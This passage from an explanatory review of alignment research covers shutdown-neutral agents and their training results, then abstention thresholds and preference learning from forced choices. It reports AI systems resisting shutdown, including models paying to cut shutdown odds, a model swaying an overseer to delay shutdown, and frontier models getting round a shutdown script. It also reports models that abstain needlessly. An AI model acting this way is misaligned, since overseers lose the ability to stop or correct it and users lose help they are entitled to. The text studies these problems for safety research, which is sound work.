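Thornley defines a trajectory as, roughly, a possible life of an artificial agent. An agent with complete preferences could be exactly indifferent between a short trajectory and a long one, but any small improvement to the long one would give it a reason to resist shutdown, and any small improvement to the short one would give it a reason to seek shutdown. Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, a condition called POST. The resulting gaps between trajectories of different lengths are much more robust than the gap between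 A and B, since no improvement, however large, makes the agent prefer one trajectory to the other.

An agent here prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. One worry is that the agent will flip a coin over whether to resist shutdown. Thornley replies that real actions only change the probabilities of different lengths of time before shutdown. A competent agent will think that it might be shut down early or late whatever it does, so it will be choosing between gambles over the same set of possible lengths.

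The next step concerns costs. Someone with no favourite flavour of ice cream would not bribe the seller to bias a wheel that picks the flavour. Thornley expects competent agents to behave similarly, and proves that an agent which meets this condition, and has preferences only between gambles over the same set of lengths, will never pay to shift probability between lengths. He calls this neutrality. Suppose an agent cares only about making paperclips:

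| Action | If shut down early | If shut down late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% chance) | 3 (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% chance) | 2 (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares the actions separately for each length. Allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip at either length, so the neutral agent allows it, even though its goal is one nobody wanted.

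Neutrality alone doesn't settle cases where one action is better if shutdown comes early and the other is better if it comes late. Thornley adds conditions that make the agent add up an action's utilities across the possible shutdown times, ignoring how the action affects the probability of each. Suppose the agent can earn its user $1 now or $3 later. Taking the $1 now earns $1 whether shutdown comes early or late, for a sum of $2. Waiting earns nothing if shutdown comes early and $3 if it comes late, for a sum of $3. The agent therefore waits, which means it can make long-term investments.

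As Thornley points out, such an agent has complete preferences over the choices it will actually face. The gaps matter during training, when it chooses between trajectories of definite lengths. His answer to the claim that capable agents will behave as if their preferences were complete is therefore partly to agree, and to choose a completion that gives no weight to staying switched on. (By contrast, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of a game in which an AI assists a human.)

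### Training agents to be neutral

To train such agents, Thornley and his collaborators use a reward that falls when an agent keeps choosing the same length. The agent repeats a task many times but cannot remember its earlier runs. In a simple game in which it collects coins, the reward in run i for a coin of value c is:

reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a constant such as 0.9, a is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length. With two lengths, repeating the first run's choice in the second run multiplies the reward by about 0.95, and switching multiplies it by about 1.05. The agent can't remember which length it chose, so it does best by choosing at random. Longer runs offer more coins, and dividing by m removes that advantage.

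Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, first tested the method on very simple agents. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended it to language models and to neural networks that had to collect coins on unfamiliar grids. The table gives the results from the later paper's online write-up. A neutrality of 1 means even odds between two lengths, and usefulness is the share of the available value that the system collects, given the length it chose. PPO and A2C are standard training algorithms. The comparison systems are agents trained with an ordinary reward, or language models without the extra training.

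| System | Neutrality: comparison | Neutrality: new reward | Usefulness: comparison | Usefulness: new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| A2C | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The language models' near-perfect scores come from multiple-choice questions about trajectories of definite lengths, such as whether to request extra time to write a better policy memo. In a harder test, the models chose whether to accept lower scores at each length in order to change the odds of shutdown, a kind of choice their training had not covered. In one question, a model drafting a mayor's speech could cut the chance of an early shutdown from 60% to 30%. Its draft would score one point less whether or not the early shutdown happened, but its expected score would rise from 6.0 to 6.5.

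Across 500 such questions, the average probability of paying fell after training from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. Each model was more likely than not to pay on over half of the questions before training, and on fewer than 1% afterwards. Choosing at random would have moved both models towards 50%, so they had learned something closer to neutrality, though a fully neutral agent would never pay. Llama also became reluctant to change the odds even when doing so would have improved its score at every length, which suggests that it had partly learned to leave shutdown alone. In an earlier experiment, a smaller Llama model could influence a human overseer to delay shutdown. It did so 91% of the time before training and 47% afterwards.

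These are small models answering hypothetical questions. Cullen and colleagues plan to test agents on realistic computer tasks, where staying switched on might help with a goal in ways not stated in any question.

### What neutrality costs

Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that this method makes agents perform worse. In one of his examples, an agent has two steps to collect coins but can press a button to extend the run to five steps and collect more. An ordinary agent presses the button, while a neutral agent presses it only half the time. The neutral agent would still press it only half the time if the longer run offered a thousand times as many coins. The usefulness score doesn't reflect this loss because it compares the agent's result only with the best possible result for the length it chose. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that expected coins would be closer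 to what people ordinarily mean by usefulness.

Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who refuses to pay taxes because, whether or not they go to jail, they would be better off with the money. Thornley discusses a similar case, in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect a parked car. The owner would rather not have paid, whether or not the windshield survives. But the owner should still pay, because paying makes a smashed windshield much less likely, and the owner prefers paying and having an intact windshield to not paying and having a smashed one. The neutral agent has no such preference between runs of different lengths. That difference supports the agent's consistency, but its users may well prefer the longer run.

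The loss is smaller than the coin game suggests if "shutdown" means only that the agent receives a particular signal. A neutral robot can still wait for traffic to pass, because being hit by a car would make it less useful without counting as shutdown. But if training also makes agents neutral about requesting extra time, they may not ask for time that their users would gladly give. A commenter on *The shutdown problem*, an earlier statement of the proposal, guessed without much confidence that any absolute constraint of this kind would be crippling.

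Neutral agents can also be reckless. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 honestly, with a 1% chance of being shut down early, or steal $2, with a 99% chance of being shut down early. If it survives, it will earn another $100. Honest work is worth about $100 on average and theft about $3, but theft brings in $1 more whether or not the agent is shut down early, so the neutral agent steals. Thornley replies that people could shut the agent down and retrain it to care about the law. This helps somewhat if the harm is a small theft, but less if one reckless act could do lasting damage.

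In other cases, a neutral agent might still resist. If it takes surviving an attempted shutdown as evidence of its own power, it may expect to make 10 paperclips rather than 2 if it resists and survives. When the utilities for each length are added up, resisting then scores 10 and not resisting scores 4. Thornley expects such an agent to resist only feebly, since surviving after hardly trying would be even better evidence of power. In his example, such resistance raises the chance of survival from 10% to 10.01%.

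An agent could also arrange in advance to stay on only if it gets good news. Suppose a coin toss will tell it how much it can earn by staying on. A robot built to prevent shutdown only after a favourable toss could raise the agent's average earnings in the longer runs from $2.50 to $3.33 without reducing them in the shorter ones. Thornley argues that such arrangements would usually take too many resources to be worthwhile, and that an agent that can't make them in advance won't resist shutdown after hearing the news. The proposal therefore depends partly on people ensuring that such arrangements continue to require a lot of resources.

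Whether these drawbacks are acceptable depends on how likely other methods are to fail. Thorstad argues that an agent that cares about people's wishes would treat an urgent request to shut down as evidence that continuing could be disastrous. He also discusses an experiment in which three leading models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, circumvented a shutdown script in 88% to 95% of runs. Instructing the models to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thornley intends neutrality as a backup for agents that have not learned to care about people's wishes or to avoid resisting shutdown, so the success of a clear instruction does not show that the backup is unnecessary.

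## How can a system tell when no verdict is the right output?

The agents in the previous section already knew which pairs their preferences left unranked. A system that learns its values from data has to work this out. The best-tested methods for deciding when to withhold an answer come from research on factual questions, where a right answer exists but the system may not know it.

### When a right answer exists

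Suppose a right answer carries no penalty, a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, and abstaining carries a penalty of d. If a system has confidence p in its best answer, its expected penalty is 1 − p if it answers and d if it abstains, so it should answer only when p is at least 1 − d. C. K. Chow published this rule, now called Chow's rule, in 1970. If the penalty for abstaining is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the system should answer only when it is at least 90% confident. The rule works only if the confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

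The value of d depends on what happens after the system abstains. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, treat the reward for abstaining as the worth of the fallback, such as a human expert or a stronger model. While their system writes a solution, a small add-on network estimates the chance that the finished solution will be correct, and the system stops if this chance falls below the worth of the fallback. On a set of olympiad mathematics problems, the small model Phi-3 was right 16% of the time when it answered everything. When it abstained on 90% of the problems, it was right on 64% of the rest.

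A system can raise its accuracy on the questions it answers by answering very few. Researchers therefore report this accuracy together with coverage, the share of inputs that get an answer. Selective risk is the share of given answers that are wrong. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Of all questions, the first model answers 0.05% wrongly and just under 5% correctly, while the second answers 8% wrongly and 72% correctly. Under Chow's costs, the first model does better only if the cost of abstaining is below about 0.11. Even then, the second model might match it by answering only the 5% of questions it is most confident about, so a fair comparison has to hold coverage fixed.

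Conformal methods set the confidence threshold to guarantee a limit on errors. For example, a developer takes 999 questions with known answers and finds the lowest threshold at which the system gives at most 49 wrong answers. The chance that it will answer the next question wrongly is then at most (49 + 1)/1,000, or 5%, even if its confidence scores are badly calibrated. The guarantee holds only if the next question comes from the same source as the 999. It is also an average over all questions, so the system may be wrong much more often on one topic. A system that always abstained would also satisfy the guarantee.

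### Rewarding a model for saying "I don't know"

Developers can also try to teach the rule through rewards. Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is above zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L). The threshold is 0.5 for L = 1, 0.75 for L = 3 and 0.9 for L = 9. This is Chow's rule with d = 1/(1 + L), because abstaining scores 1 point less than a right answer and an error scores 1 + L less. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao et al., 2026) notes that the common scheme of +1, 0 and −1 sets the threshold at 50% for every question. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating a threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake, so a test with a 75% threshold would deduct 3 points.

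Trained models often don't follow the rule. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small language model on school mathematics problems with different penalties. Before training, the model abstained on 2% of the problems and was right on about 70% of those it answered.

| Penalty for an error | Confidence needed under Chow's rule | Problems on which the trained model abstained |
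|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.9 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.9 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.4 | 90% | at least 99% (two runs) |

Chow's rule applies to each problem separately, so raising the penalty should make the model abstain on the hardest problems first. Instead, the model behaved almost as if it were making one decision for the whole set. At low penalties it answered most of the problems it was likely to get wrong. At the highest penalty it abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. The run with a penalty of 2.9 kept answering because its accuracy rose above 75% during training. That run was somewhat selective, abstaining on 11% of the problems that were originally hard for it and 1% of the others.

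*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows how a model can collapse into almost never answering. A network doesn't store a separate decision for each question, so losing points on hard questions also makes it less likely to answer easy ones. If a is the current chance of answering, the size of each correction is proportional to a(1 − a), which is close to zero when a is. The reward for right answers then has almost no effect, and neither does the usual penalty for straying from the original model, which developers might have expected to prevent the collapse.

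They tested this on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions. Within ten training steps, a small model's median chance of answering questions it knew well fell from 100% to below 1%. It still got 94% to 97% of them right when the researchers forced it to answer. When they removed the reward signal only from the hard questions, the median stayed at 100%. The average reward rises towards zero during such a collapse, so a developer watching only that number would see an improvement.

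A common training technique can also cancel the developer's chosen penalty, L. It samples a group of responses to the same question and rescales their rewards by how much those rewards vary. If all but one abstain, the rescaled reward of the one that answers depends on whether it is right or wrong, but not on L. The effective threshold for answering is then 50%, even if the developer set L at 4.5 to require 82%.

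One way to discourage needless abstention is to penalise it during training. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a model on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions and varied the penalty for saying "I don't know" to an answerable one.

| Penalty for needless abstention | Abstained on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Accuracy on answerable questions |
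|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.2% | 82.4% | 46.1% |
| 0.5 | 22.8% | 63.9% | 57.1% |
| 1 | 20.4% | 68.1% | 57.2% |

Adding a penalty made the model more useful on answerable questions but also made it answer more of the unanswerable ones. On unanswerable questions, the model earned most of its reward by explaining what was missing, such as the definition of y in a question that asked for x² + y. With the full penalty, the trained model abstained and correctly identified what was missing on 55% of unanswerable questions, up from less than 1% before training. Such explanations would also be valuable for value judgments, where an unexplained "no verdict" could have several causes.

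A fixed penalty also commits the model to one attitude to risk. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proposes a new method for training a model to follow thresholds stated in the prompt. It reports that an earlier attempt to do this failed to make the model behave differently at different thresholds.

Another solution keeps the decision to abstain out of training. In the design that Che and colleagues recommend, the model always answers and also reports a confidence c. It scores 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so it does best on average by reporting its true chance of being right. The developer applies Chow's threshold only when the model is in use. The model also needs a separate reward for right answers, because otherwise it could raise its score by giving worse ones. An honest report scores 0.79 on average when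 the answer has a 30% chance of being right, but 1 when the answer is certain to be wrong.

Experiments by Zhang and colleagues support this separation. The researchers trained models for accuracy alone and used a separate confidence estimate to decide which answers to withhold. For the same share of questions answered, the average error rate was 1.5 to 9.4 percentage points lower than with three methods that train the model itself to abstain. Developers could also freely adjust the threshold for withholding answers. With the best of the other three methods, changing the reward for abstaining moved the share of questions answered by less than five percentage points in eight of nine settings.

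### What carries over to values

These methods all need a right answer to check the model's confidence against, and some questions about values have one. If a policy's effect on welfare is unknown but measurable, a system can learn how often its estimates are correct and abstain when it is too unsure. It can also learn to predict what people would choose. If 60% of people would choose policy A over policy B, a calibrated model gives A a probability of 60%. With a threshold of 75%, it abstains, just as it would on a trivia question if it were 60% confident in its answer. More data would help with the trivia question but not with the policies, because 60% of people would still choose A.

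Incomparability is harder to handle this way. If A and B are incomparable, "A is better" and "B is better" are both wrong, and a well-informed system should be certain of this. It should return no verdict because it understands the options, whereas under Chow's rule a system abstains only when it doubts its answer. The rule can also fail to make a system abstain. Suppose people find A and B incomparable but, when they have to choose, nearly always pick A because it favours liberty. A model trained on their choices would become highly confident in A, and a conformal guarantee based on those choices would ensure only that the model usually matches them.

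Developers could instead make "incomparable" a possible answer and collect examples of it. The benchmark that Pan and colleagues used similarly tests whether models abstain on several kinds of question, including subjective ones. A model can be calibrated against such labels. But people may call a question subjective because it is a matter of taste, because they disagree about it, or because the options are incomparable, so the label "subjective" doesn't single out incomparability.

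Using a score instead of right answers leaves the same problem. Davidov and colleagues extend their method to other kinds of reward and test it on avoiding toxic text. But the method assumes that every finished response has a reward, and it determines only when falling back would be worth more.

### Why ordinary optimisers miss incomparability

Wang argues that current AI agents cannot identify incomparable options because their designers build them as optimisers. As the example of the two policies showed, a single weighted sum cannot leave two options unranked.

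Some systems avoid weights by computing a Pareto front, the set of options that cannot be improved on one objective without a loss on another. In one of Wang's examples, researchers simulated hundreds of policies for distributing donated livers in the United States and compared outcomes including total deaths, regional differences in access and transport distance. They used the front to rule out policies that were worse than another on every outcome, and left policymakers to choose among the rest. Policies A and B would both be on such a front, since one is better for liberty and the other for welfare. But two options can be on the front even when the choice between them is easy, as in Wang's example of preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Two equally good options can also be on it, such as two baskets of fruit that a shopper likes equally, one with more apples and the other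 with more oranges.

A system could also use entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probabilities over the options. High entropy could indicate a hard choice, but Wang points out that it could equally indicate ignorance or a tie. That is true of a single comparison, but several comparisons could rule out a tie by applying the small-improvement test. They still couldn't distinguish incomparability from ignorance. To do that, a developer would have to supply the missing facts and see whether the probabilities stayed evenly spread.

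Language models complicate the argument because they can write that a choice is hard. Wang replies that they are predicting text, not weighing objectives of their own. A model could in principle learn to predict which options people find incomparable. Wang doubts this is practical, because the people labelling the examples would have to distinguish incomparability from indifference and uncertainty, which takes careful conceptual work. Having a small group of experts label the examples instead would raise the question of whom they represent.

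Wang thinks that the failure to identify incomparable options causes three problems for alignment:

- The blockage problem is that many alignment strategies need precise weights when no single set is correct. Even if every ethics expert agreed that a choice was hard, an agent that always found a best option would be misaligned with them.
- The untrustworthiness problem concerns how people react to such an agent. We would suspect that something was wrong with Sartre's student if he had found his choice easy, and we may be just as reluctant to trust a machine that never finds a choice hard.
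- The unreliability problem affects training data. Someone who chooses Lisbon over Barcelona may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have formed a preference while deliberating. The record of the choice is the same in each case.

The unreliability problem is the strongest of these because it doesn't depend on a theory of value. Even someone who thinks every pair of options has a correct ranking should want to know which recorded choices were arbitrary. The blockage problem arises only if some options are incomparable, or at least if no set of weights is correct. The untrustworthiness problem is the weakest, since a system could win trust by saying that choices are hard without being able to tell whether they are. Wang concedes that people have long let ordinary software make choices without requiring it to recognise hard ones, but thinks the issue matters more for AI agents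 because they are more general and less closely supervised.

### A panel of reward models

Wang suggests giving an agent several reward models that weight the objectives slightly differently. The agent has a verdict only when all the models agree, as with the permissible orderings of Hájek and Rabinowicz, and otherwise it reports a hard choice. Ordinary ensembles combine their members' outputs by voting or averaging, which would hide the disagreement that marks a hard choice. Wang has not built or tested the idea.

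The two policies show how it would work with a panel of three members, which give liberty weights of 0.3, 0.45 and 0.6.

| Option (liberty, welfare) | Weight 0.3 | Weight 0.45 | Weight 0.6 | Panel's verdict against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (4, 6) | 5.40 | 5.10 | 4.80 | |
| A (8, 3) | 4.50 | 5.25 | 6.00 | none |
| A+ (8.5, 3) | 4.65 | 5.48 | 6.30 | none |
| A with a larger improvement (11.5, 3) | 5.55 | 6.83 | 8.10 | better |
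| A poor policy (2, 2) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | worse |

The panel passes the small-improvement test and gives clear verdicts when the gap is large enough. The two most extreme members determine the verdict in every row, because with two values and weighted sums, an option that wins at both ends of the range also wins everywhere between them. If the panel's weights were 0.45, 0.5 and 0.6, all its members would rank A above B and there would be no hard choice.

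The example also assumes that every member has the correct liberty and welfare scores. Real reward models have to learn from limited data, and two of them can disagree because one has learned badly. Wang stresses that uncertainty and incomparability are different, but disagreement within the panel could come from either. A developer could train several models at each permissible weight, using different samples of the data. Disagreement among models with the same weight would suggest uncertainty, and disagreement that appeared only between models with different weights would suggest incomparability. This would multiply the cost of a design that Wang already expects to be slower and more expensive than a single model.

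### How much agreement to demand

A cautious developer might refuse to choose weights and let the panel rank two options only if one is better on every criterion. As the content moderation example showed, this would rarely happen. For two random options and k independent criteria, the chance of a verdict is 2^(1−k), which falls from 50% for two criteria to 6.25% for five and about 0.2% for ten.

Suppose a system returns a verdict only when one option beats another on every criterion. Options that do well on one criterion often do well on others, as when a policy that reduces poverty also improves health, and this makes verdicts more common. But people have usually discarded any option that is worse than another on every criterion before they seriously consider the rest. None of the remaining options beats another on every criterion, so the system would never return a verdict on them.

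Limiting the permissible weights has a large effect on how many pairs of policies get a verdict. Suppose the differences between two policies on liberty and on welfare are drawn independently from the same bell curve, centred on zero. The share of pairs that get a verdict then depends only on the range of permissible weights.

| Permissible weights on liberty | Pairs with a verdict |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 50% |
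| 0.3 to 0.6 | 82% |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 94% |
| 0.45 only | 100% |

The effect is larger with more criteria. If ten criteria start with equal weights and each weight may vary by up to 25% in either direction, roughly half of random pairs get a verdict, compared with 0.2% when any weights are allowed.

These percentages are the panel's coverage, the share of cases in which it returns a verdict. For factual questions, a developer can plot coverage against selective risk, the error rate among the answers given, and see how many errors a stricter threshold prevents. With a panel for incomparable options, the developer can't draw this curve unless someone first decides which pairs are incomparable. Widening the range makes the panel return fewer verdicts, but without an error count the developer can't tell whether the lost verdicts were wrong.

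Developers could try to estimate the range of weights a person accepts from that person's judgments. They could show someone B alongside versions of A with higher and higher liberty scores, and note when the person first ranks A above B. If this happens at a score of 11, the lowest weight the person accepts is 0.3, because A and B are worth the same at that weight. They could then lower A's score. If the person first ranks A below B at a score of 6, the highest weight is 0.6. This procedure requires people to report accurately that they have no ranking, which Wang doubts they can reliably do.

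It also leaves open how to combine different people's answers. Suppose one person accepts weights from 0.3 to 0.6 and another accepts weights from 0.5 to 0.7. If the developer allows every weight that either person accepts, the range is 0.3 to 0.7, and the panel returns no verdict on A and B. If the developer allows only the weights that both accept, the range is 0.5 to 0.6, and the panel ranks A first.

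## What is lost when people are forced to choose?

A developer can learn which weights a person accepts only if that person can report having no ranking. Most preference data instead come from forced choices, in which people must pick one option and can't report a tie or say they can't decide. People who would rather not choose still give an answer, and the learner treats it like any other. How much error this causes depends on how undecided people choose when they have to.

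### One kidney, two patients

*Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) compared people who had to choose with people who didn't. Online workers in the United States saw 15 pairs of hypothetical patients who needed the same kidney. The patients differed in age, number of dependent children and how much they drank before diagnosis, and whoever didn't get the kidney would probably die within a year. One group of 62 people could pick one of the patients or "flip a coin to decide who receives the kidney". Another group of 60 had to pick a patient.

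The first group cast 581 votes for the more popular patient in each pair, 74 for the less popular one and 275 for the coin. The second group cast 751 and 149. An analyst with only the first group's votes might try to work out the forced result in one of two ways. Dropping the coin votes gives the popular patients 581 of 655 votes, or 89%. Counting each coin vote as half a vote for each patient gives them 718.5 of 930, or 77%. The forced group actually gave them 83%, and statistical tests rejected both methods. (The tests treated every vote as independent although each person cast 15, so they overstate the certainty somewhat.)

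| Question | Popular patient / other / coin | Popular share, coin votes dropped | Popular share, coin votes split | Popular share, forced group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 / 5 / 26 | 86% | 71% | 63% |
| 5 | 37 / 0 / 25 | 100% | 80% | 85% |
| 10 | 22 / 5 / 35 | 81% | 64% | 90% |
| All 15 | 581 / 74 / 275 | 89% | 77% | 83% |

No other fixed split of the coin votes reproduces the forced choices either. Matching the overall result would require giving 71% of the coin votes to the popular patient, but matching question 1 would require 32% and matching question 10 would require 97%. Results for single questions are noisy, with about 60 people in each group, but chance is a poor explanation for question 10, where more than half of the people who could flip a coin did so, yet nine in ten of those who couldn't chose the same patient.

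McElfresh and colleagues saw a pattern throughout their studies that may explain such results. Suppose two patients are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People who must choose overwhelmingly favour the lighter drinker, but most would flip a coin if they could. Because nearly all of them use the extra drink to break the tie, the forced votes look like strong support for penalising it.

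The coin option has its own ambiguity. Some people may have a definite view that a lottery is the fairest way to allocate the kidney, and others may want to avoid personal responsibility for a death. The 275 coin votes therefore include an unknown number of verdicts in favour of a lottery. (Other researchers have since given the same questions to language models.)

### Why people choose the coin

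To find out what the coin votes meant, the researchers wrote down several possible reasons as mathematical models. Each model values a patient by a weighted sum of the three features, then gives a score to each possible response: one patient, the other patient, or the coin. The probability of a response is exp(its score) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all three. The models differ in how they score the coin:

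- In difference models, people choose the coin when the two patients' values are close. The researchers also included a reversed version, in which people choose it when the values are far apart.
- In desirability models, people choose it when neither patient seems a good enough candidate, or when both seem very good ones.
- In the conflict model, people choose it unless one patient beats the other on every feature by some margin.

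In a second study, 132 people each saw 40 random pairs with the coin option, and another 132 did the same task without it. The researchers left out 26 people who never used the coin. They fitted each model to half of each person's answers and tested it on the other half. The last column below shows the probability each model typically gave to the answers people chose. Guessing among three responses would give 33%.

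| Model | Best for, coin allowed (of 106) | Best for, forced (of 132) | Typical probability, coin allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small difference | 29 | 26 | 43% |
| Large difference | 11 | 31 | 41% |
| Both patients poor | 8 | 1 | 41% |
| Both patients good | 22 | 1 | 44% |
| Conflict | 0 | 2 | 39% |
| Standard logit | 5 | 4 | 41% |
| Small neural network | 30 | 61 | 32% |
| Random answers | 1 | 6 | 33% |

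Some people fit the common assumption that people are undecided only between near-equals, but no single reason fits everyone. The differences are small, and 20 answers per person is not much to fit a model to. The neural network was the best model for 30 people but did slightly worse than guessing for the typical person, because it overfitted. The reversed difference model makes little sense as psychology, so its success with 31 people in the forced group suggests that the best-fitting model may not reflect a person's reasons.

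The conflict model's failure doesn't show that conflict is rare. The model uses only the feature on which a patient compares worst, not how far ahead the patient is on the others. Someone who trades features off against each other, but only within a range of weights, would not answer as the model predicts.

### Several priorities in one person

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) represents conflict in a way that allows trade-offs, with a person judging an automated decision rule by several weighted priorities. Someone thinking about which group a runaway trolley should spare might want to save as many people as possible, protect family members, and keep harm from falling disproportionately on protected groups. The person can rank all the possible rules by any one priority, but may have no complete ranking overall.

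When the person compares two options, the priorities supply evidence for each side. An ordinary scoring model subtracts one side from the other and keeps only the difference. Flanigan and Si keep the total as well. Take policies A and B from earlier sections, with a weight of 0.45 on liberty. A's lead of 4 on liberty is worth 1.8 and B's lead of 3 on welfare is worth 1.65, so the difference is 0.15 and the total is 3.45. The two numbers separate two kinds of indecision:

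- Indifference means that the total is below a threshold, so little is at stake either way. Their example is whether the trolley should hit a plastic bag or an old sandwich.
- Conflict means that the total is large enough but the difference is less than a set share of it. Their example is a choice between one's mother and 1,000 strangers.

With the share set at 25%, A and B are in conflict, because the gap between them, 0.15, is only about 4% of the total, 3.45. The improved policy A+ leads B by about 10% of the total, so those two are also in conflict, as the small-improvement argument requires. This rule is closely related to a range of permissible weights, because at 25% it gives a verdict only if the leading option would stay ahead after every weight in its favour fell by 25% and every weight against it rose by 25%.

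In this model, indifference can hold between options that aren't exactly equal. If the threshold for indifference is high, it holds even between A+ and A, although A+ is better on liberty and no worse on welfare. A developer who wants to preserve such small but clear improvements has to set the threshold low.

In the model, forced choices also lose information that has nothing to do with indecision, because some priorities concern the whole pattern of decisions and a question about one case can't capture them. Suppose a rule must assign each of two equally useful goods to either a relative or a stranger. A person who cares about equality wants each recipient to get one. When asked who should get the first good, this person would favour whoever isn't getting the second, but the question leaves that open.

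Flanigan and Si prove that in cases like this the evidence about equality cancels out exactly, so no number of forced comparisons can reveal its weight. If the person gives equality a weight of 0.9 and family 0.1, the learner detects only the concern for family and assigns both goods to the relative. By the person's own weights, that allocation scores 0.10, while giving one good to each person scores 0.95. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to state their priorities in words before they make comparisons, though some weights would still need a different kind of question.

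### How forced answers distort the weights

Flanigan and Si then simulated people who are sometimes undecided but have to answer anyway. Each decision involved five candidates for a benefit, described by five features with random values between 0 and 1. The simulated person had a true weight for each feature, and the learner estimated these weights from the person's answers about which of two candidates the rule should select. It used active learning, which selects the question likely to be most informative at each step. The researchers repeated this for 40 random sets of true weights, with both thresholds for indecision at 0.25.

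The learner assumed that all answers followed the Bradley-Terry formula. This was correct when the person had a clear preference, but an undecided person instead flipped a coin, went by the most important feature that clearly favoured one side, or picked the candidate who most resembled them. All three habits produced errors in the learned weights of between 14% and 24% of the largest possible error. When undecided people answered according to the formula, the error was negligible.

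| How undecided people pick | Average regret | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.5% | 21% |
| Most important feature | 1.1% | 17% |
| Resemblance to themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

Regret here is the value lost when the learned rule doesn't choose the best candidate. Average regret is given as a share of the typical gap in value between the best and worst candidates. Worst-case regret compares the largest loss the rule could cause with the largest possible gap. Average regret stays low because weights that are wrong in size can still point in roughly the right direction and select the right candidate. For example, when people chose by their most important feature, the learner gave it about 0.13 too much weight, but that feature already mattered most to them. Choosing by resemblance did more damage because it pulled the weights towards the person's own traits, which may have little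 to do with their values.

Nobody knows how common each habit is. The kidney votes suggest that undecided people don't generally choose at random. If they did, the popular patient on question 10 would have received about 64% of the forced votes, not 90%.

### Learning from "I can't decide"

In further simulations, people could report that they were undecided. Flanigan and Si compared a learner that used these reports, a learner that ignored them, and a learner that received only forced answers. They gave the third learner an advantage by having its simulated people follow the Bradley-Terry formula even when undecided. The weight error in the table is the sum of the errors in the five weights, and its maximum is 2.

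| Learner | Weight error after 100 questions (thresholds 0.4) | Average regret after 25 questions (thresholds 0.4) | Average regret after 25 questions (thresholds 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answers only | 0.16 | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Reports thrown away | 0.34 | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| Reports used | 0.014 | 0.03% | 0.03% |

With thresholds of 0.4, the learner that used the reports got its weight error below 0.05 after about 25 questions, a realistic number to ask one person.

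The two policies show why a report of indecision can be very informative. Ignoring noise, a learner who hears a forced "A" can infer only that the weight on liberty is above 0.43. If the share is 25%, a reported conflict puts the weight between about 0.31 and 0.56, and a clear "A" from someone who could have reported a conflict puts it above 0.56. The third possible answer divides the range more finely and limits the weight from both sides.

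A single "undecided" button worked almost as well as separate buttons for conflict and indifference, and the learner did about as well when it had to estimate the thresholds along with the weights. Forcing people to choose worked better only when the thresholds were so high that people were undecided about most questions. Even then, the comparison assumed that people's forced answers still followed the formula.

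The simulated people reported their indecision accurately, apart from some noise. Flanigan and Si warn that real people may report indecision too often, to avoid the effort of deciding. They also note that the benefit may be smaller if the learner can't choose its own questions. For evidence that people experience indecision, they examined 20 interviews from an earlier kidney study, in which each person talked through three choices. They found at least one sign of indecision in 18 interviews, and signs on two or more of the choices in eight. But those signs included hedging and self-correction, which are also common when people think aloud before making a confident choice.

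### Adding ties to Bradley-Terry

Statisticians have had ways to use undecided answers since the 1960s. Rao and Kupper (1967) reasoned that a judge can't perceive very small differences and will call a tie when the perceived difference falls below a threshold. Their model changes the Bradley-Terry formula by one number, θ:

P(response 1 preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + θ × exp(r₂))

The chance that response 2 is preferred is given by the same formula with the scores swapped, and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. If θ is 1, ties never happen and the formula is ordinary Bradley-Terry. If θ is 3, two responses with equal scores tie half the time. The chance of a tie falls to 42% when one response leads by 1 and to 25% when it leads by 2. Davidson (1970) proposed a similar model, in which the chance of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two responses' chances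 of winning. In Davidson's model, unlike Rao and Kupper's, the odds between the two responses when there is no tie are the same as in Bradley-Terry.

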